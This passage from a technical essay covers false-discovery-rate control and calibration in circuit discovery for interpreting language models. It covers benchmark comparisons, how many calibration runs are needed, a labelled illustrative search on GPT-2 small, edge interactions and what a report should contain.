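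Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, list the false and missed edges for each of InterpBench's 16 main networks. Their own method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component's activity from that of earlier components, without any patching. They give an empty circuit a precision of zero, but for the FDR an empty circuit contains no false discoveries. Recalculating the averages from their figures changes the ranking:

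| Method | Published precision | FDR | Standard deviation of the false share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 51% | 30% | 0.42 | 30% |
| The same with integrated gradients | 85% | 15% | 0.31 | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 71% | 11% | 0.30 | 40% |

CircuitLasso has the lowest FDR partly because it reported no edges for three networks. A calibration check should therefore also include power, since a search can achieve an FDR of zero by never reporting an edge. These FDRs are also imprecise. For example, all of CircuitLasso's false edges came from two networks.

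We can learn less about false edges from the latest large comparison of methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One successful entry resampled the training data and removed edges whose attribution scores kept changing sign. This may well remove some false edges, but no listed submission has a score on MIB's network with a known circuit.

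That network also shows a problem with using known circuits as the standard. Ranking its edges by exact patching gave an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 from random scores. *MIB* used fewer examples for this slow method, which may have lowered its score, but also suggests that the effect of one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing several. An edge outside the known circuit can still have a patching effect above the tolerance. A test of μ_e, the edge's average patching effect, would be right to report that edge, but a comparison with the known circuit would count it as an error. A calibration check should therefore count errors against the null hypothesis that the pipeline tests.

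### How many runs does a check need?

If the share of false edges varies between runs with a standard deviation s, the average over R independent runs has a standard error of

s / √R.

If the true FDR is 10% and the proportion of false discoveries has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, averaging 100 runs gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. The measured rate would then usually be between 6% and 14%.

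| Standard deviation between runs | Runs for a standard error of 2 points | Runs for 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 225 | 900 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 1,600 |

The fraction of false edges varies more from run to run when each run reports fewer edges. If each edge independently had a 10% chance of being false, the standard deviation of that fraction would be about 0.21 for circuits of two edges and 0.03 for circuits of 100. In practice, edges tested on the same prompts tend to be wrong together, which makes the standard deviation larger.

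A hundred runs are enough to detect a serious failure. If a pipeline states a 10% rate and its true rate is 15%, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference about 80% of the time with 99 runs. Detecting a true rate of 12% as reliably takes about 620 runs. For the family-wise error rate, the researcher records only whether each run contains any false edge. If none of 59 runs contains one, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

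These calculations assume independent runs, but in Yin and colleagues' experiment, the total number of errors was the same in all three trials for 11 of the 16 networks, whichever method they used, so more trials on those networks would have added little. With 16 networks and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 7.5 points, so a measured FDR of 15% could easily be 5% or 25% on a wider range of networks.

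More networks are hard to find. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded 48 of InterpBench's networks because they had the same circuits as others, and its final collection of 41 falls into only 23 groups of related networks. Attempts to train networks for 30 more programs produced only eight that passed the paper's checks. At that success rate, 225 new networks would take about 840 programs. Simulating searches from stored effects is much easier, but it can't show whether the error rate holds for other networks.

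The researcher should also fix the number of calibration runs in advance or use a confidence sequence.

### One search from start to finish

The following search is an illustration with invented results. It uses the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and the bets from the earlier example.

1. **Write the plan.** The population is all prompts from MIB's 43 templates, with a random template for each prompt. The corruption replaces the repeated name with a third one. The measure is the absolute change in the right name's probability, the tolerance δ is 0.1, and the target FDR α is 10%. All 32,491 edges are candidates.
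2. **Screen the edges.** The researcher scores every edge with integrated gradients on 1,000 prompt pairs and keeps the top 500. Mistakes here can lose important edges but can't cause false discoveries. The researcher can also use these pairs to choose the bets.
3. **Test the survivors.** Each round draws a new pair and patches every edge still under test. One capital bets that the edge's effect is above 0.1, and another bets that it is below. Testing of an edge stops when either capital reaches 5,000, or after 300 pairs.
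4. **Select.** The researcher applies e-BH to the 500 e-values for keeping edges, and separately to the 500 for removing them, each with a 10% target.
5. **Test the circuit.** The researcher measures the faithfulness of the assembled circuit on another 1,000 new pairs.

An edge with a constant effect of 0.3 reaches 5,000 after 26 pairs. An edge with no effect takes 90 pairs to reach the level for removal, and one with a constant effect of 0.05 takes 175. Step 3 needs at most 150,000 patching runs, compared with almost 10 million for testing every edge on 300 pairs.

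Suppose the search keeps 60 edges, removes 390 and leaves 50 undecided. With 60 discoveries, e-BH requires an e-value of about 83, so some edges may pass without ever reaching 5,000. The share of false edges among those kept averages at most 10% over repeated searches, but this circuit could contain no false edges or more than six.

The plan also has to state which circuit step 5 will test. Here it is the 60 kept edges plus the 50 undecided ones, and the claim is that faithfulness exceeds 80%. Faithfulness is a ratio, but the researcher can avoid dividing by small numbers on individual prompts. For each pair, they calculate

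m − 0.8b − 0.2b′,

where m is the circuit's logit difference, and b and b′ are the full model's on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the model does better on clean prompts on average, faithfulness exceeds 80% exactly when the average of this quantity is positive.

Suppose the averages are 3.0 for m, 3.5 for b and 0 for b′. The result is 0.2, and faithfulness is 86%. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error over 1,000 pairs is 0.03, so the circuit clearly passes. If it had failed, the researcher could have added edges and tested it again, but only on a fourth set of prompts.

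### Good edges can make a bad circuit

Step 5 is necessary because the edge tests don't establish whether the circuit suffices. They patch one edge at a time in an otherwise intact model, whereas the faithfulness test corrupts more than 32,000 edges at once. Many effects below the tolerance can add up, and the screening step may have dropped important edges.

Edges can also interact. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* defines the interaction between two edges as the change in the output measure from patching both, minus the sum of the changes from patching each alone. If two edges are interchangeable, patching either one alone may change nothing, while patching both lowers the logit difference by 3.5. The interaction is then −3.5, and the edge tests would miss both.

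For small changes to two edges that enter the same input, the interaction is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in what the edges carry, and Q describes how the gradient of the output measure changes with that input. If the rest of the computation were linear, Q would be zero and the effects would simply add up.

The *MIB* results suggest that this matters in practice. *MIB* ranked edges by their exact patching effects and measured the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.02. In the larger Qwen-2.5 model, it was 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best approximate method and 0.72 for random rankings. The smaller number of examples may explain part of this difference.

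### What a report should contain

Readers can judge an error rate only if they know which claims it covers and how the search reached them. A report should therefore include:

- the model, prompt generator, corruption, measure, tolerance and candidate edges, and when the researcher chose each;
- every attempt, including failed runs, other settings and other copies of an agent;
- the stopping rule for each edge and for the whole search, with the number of prompts used;
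- separate lists of kept, removed, undecided and untested edges, with their e-values or p-values;
- an interval for each edge's effect, preferably from prompts that played no part in selecting it;
- the exact guarantee and its assumptions;
- the faithfulness of the final circuit on new prompts;
- any calibration results, with the number of networks and runs.

For the invented search, the guarantee could read: "Of the edges kept from the 500 screened, the expected share with an average effect of 0.1 or less is at most 10%, assuming independent prompt pairs from the stated generator." This does not mean that the circuit is 90% correct.

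Software could produce much of this automatically. *CircuitKIT* already saves the scores from thirteen search methods in a common format and connects them to six diagnostics and matched baselines. Such a file could also record e-values and stopping times, but not attempts that a researcher made outside the software.

### Is the effort worthwhile?

The objection that large effects don't need any of this is largely right. Suppose a researcher tests each edge of GPT-2 small once on 100 pairs, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and reports only edges with a measured effect of at least 0.1. Even if every edge's true effect were exactly at the tolerance, only about one false edge would pass. For a claim about a few very strong edges, a high cut-off and a second measurement on new prompts are enough.

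Published circuits often contain hundreds of edges, many of which are not strong. A sequential test needs only a few prompts to pass the strong ones.

A more serious concern is that strict error control leaves out real components. Missed edges already accounted for 72–81% of all errors in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and stricter thresholds would add to them. Whether false edges or missed edges are worse depends on how the circuit will be used. Yin and colleagues consider false edges generally more problematic in practice, but someone who wants to disable a harmful behaviour may do little damage by removing an unnecessary edge, and could leave the behaviour intact by missing an important one.

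Researchers can use more prompts, accept a higher FDR in exploratory work, and list undecided edges instead of omitting them. They can also check the screening step by testing a random sample of the edges it dropped, but in a large network this check can miss many important edges. If they test 300 of 31,991 dropped edges and find that none matter, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dropped edges matter, which still allows for about 320 important ones.

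Others would argue that a circuit only has to be useful. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies, using data in which profession and gender always matched. They ranked the internal features of the small model Pythia-70M by their influence on the prediction, picked out by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 90.5%. They needed no error rate for edges, because they could measure directly whether the intervention worked.

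A method can also preserve a model's behaviour better than another method but be worse at finding the right edges. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, edge-level Subnetwork Probing had a median precision of 50%, compared with 60% for edge attribution patching. But its faithfulness was closer to 1, with an average gap of 0.05 compared with 0.17. On these results, Subnetwork Probing is the better choice for someone who wants a small model that performs the task.

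When researchers can test a circuit's intended use directly, they should do so on new data, and they may not need a guarantee for each edge. They still have to account for how many interventions they tried before one worked. A guarantee for edges matters more when other people will rely on the list of edges, for example to decide which parts of a model to inspect, and can't otherwise find out that a listed edge does nothing.
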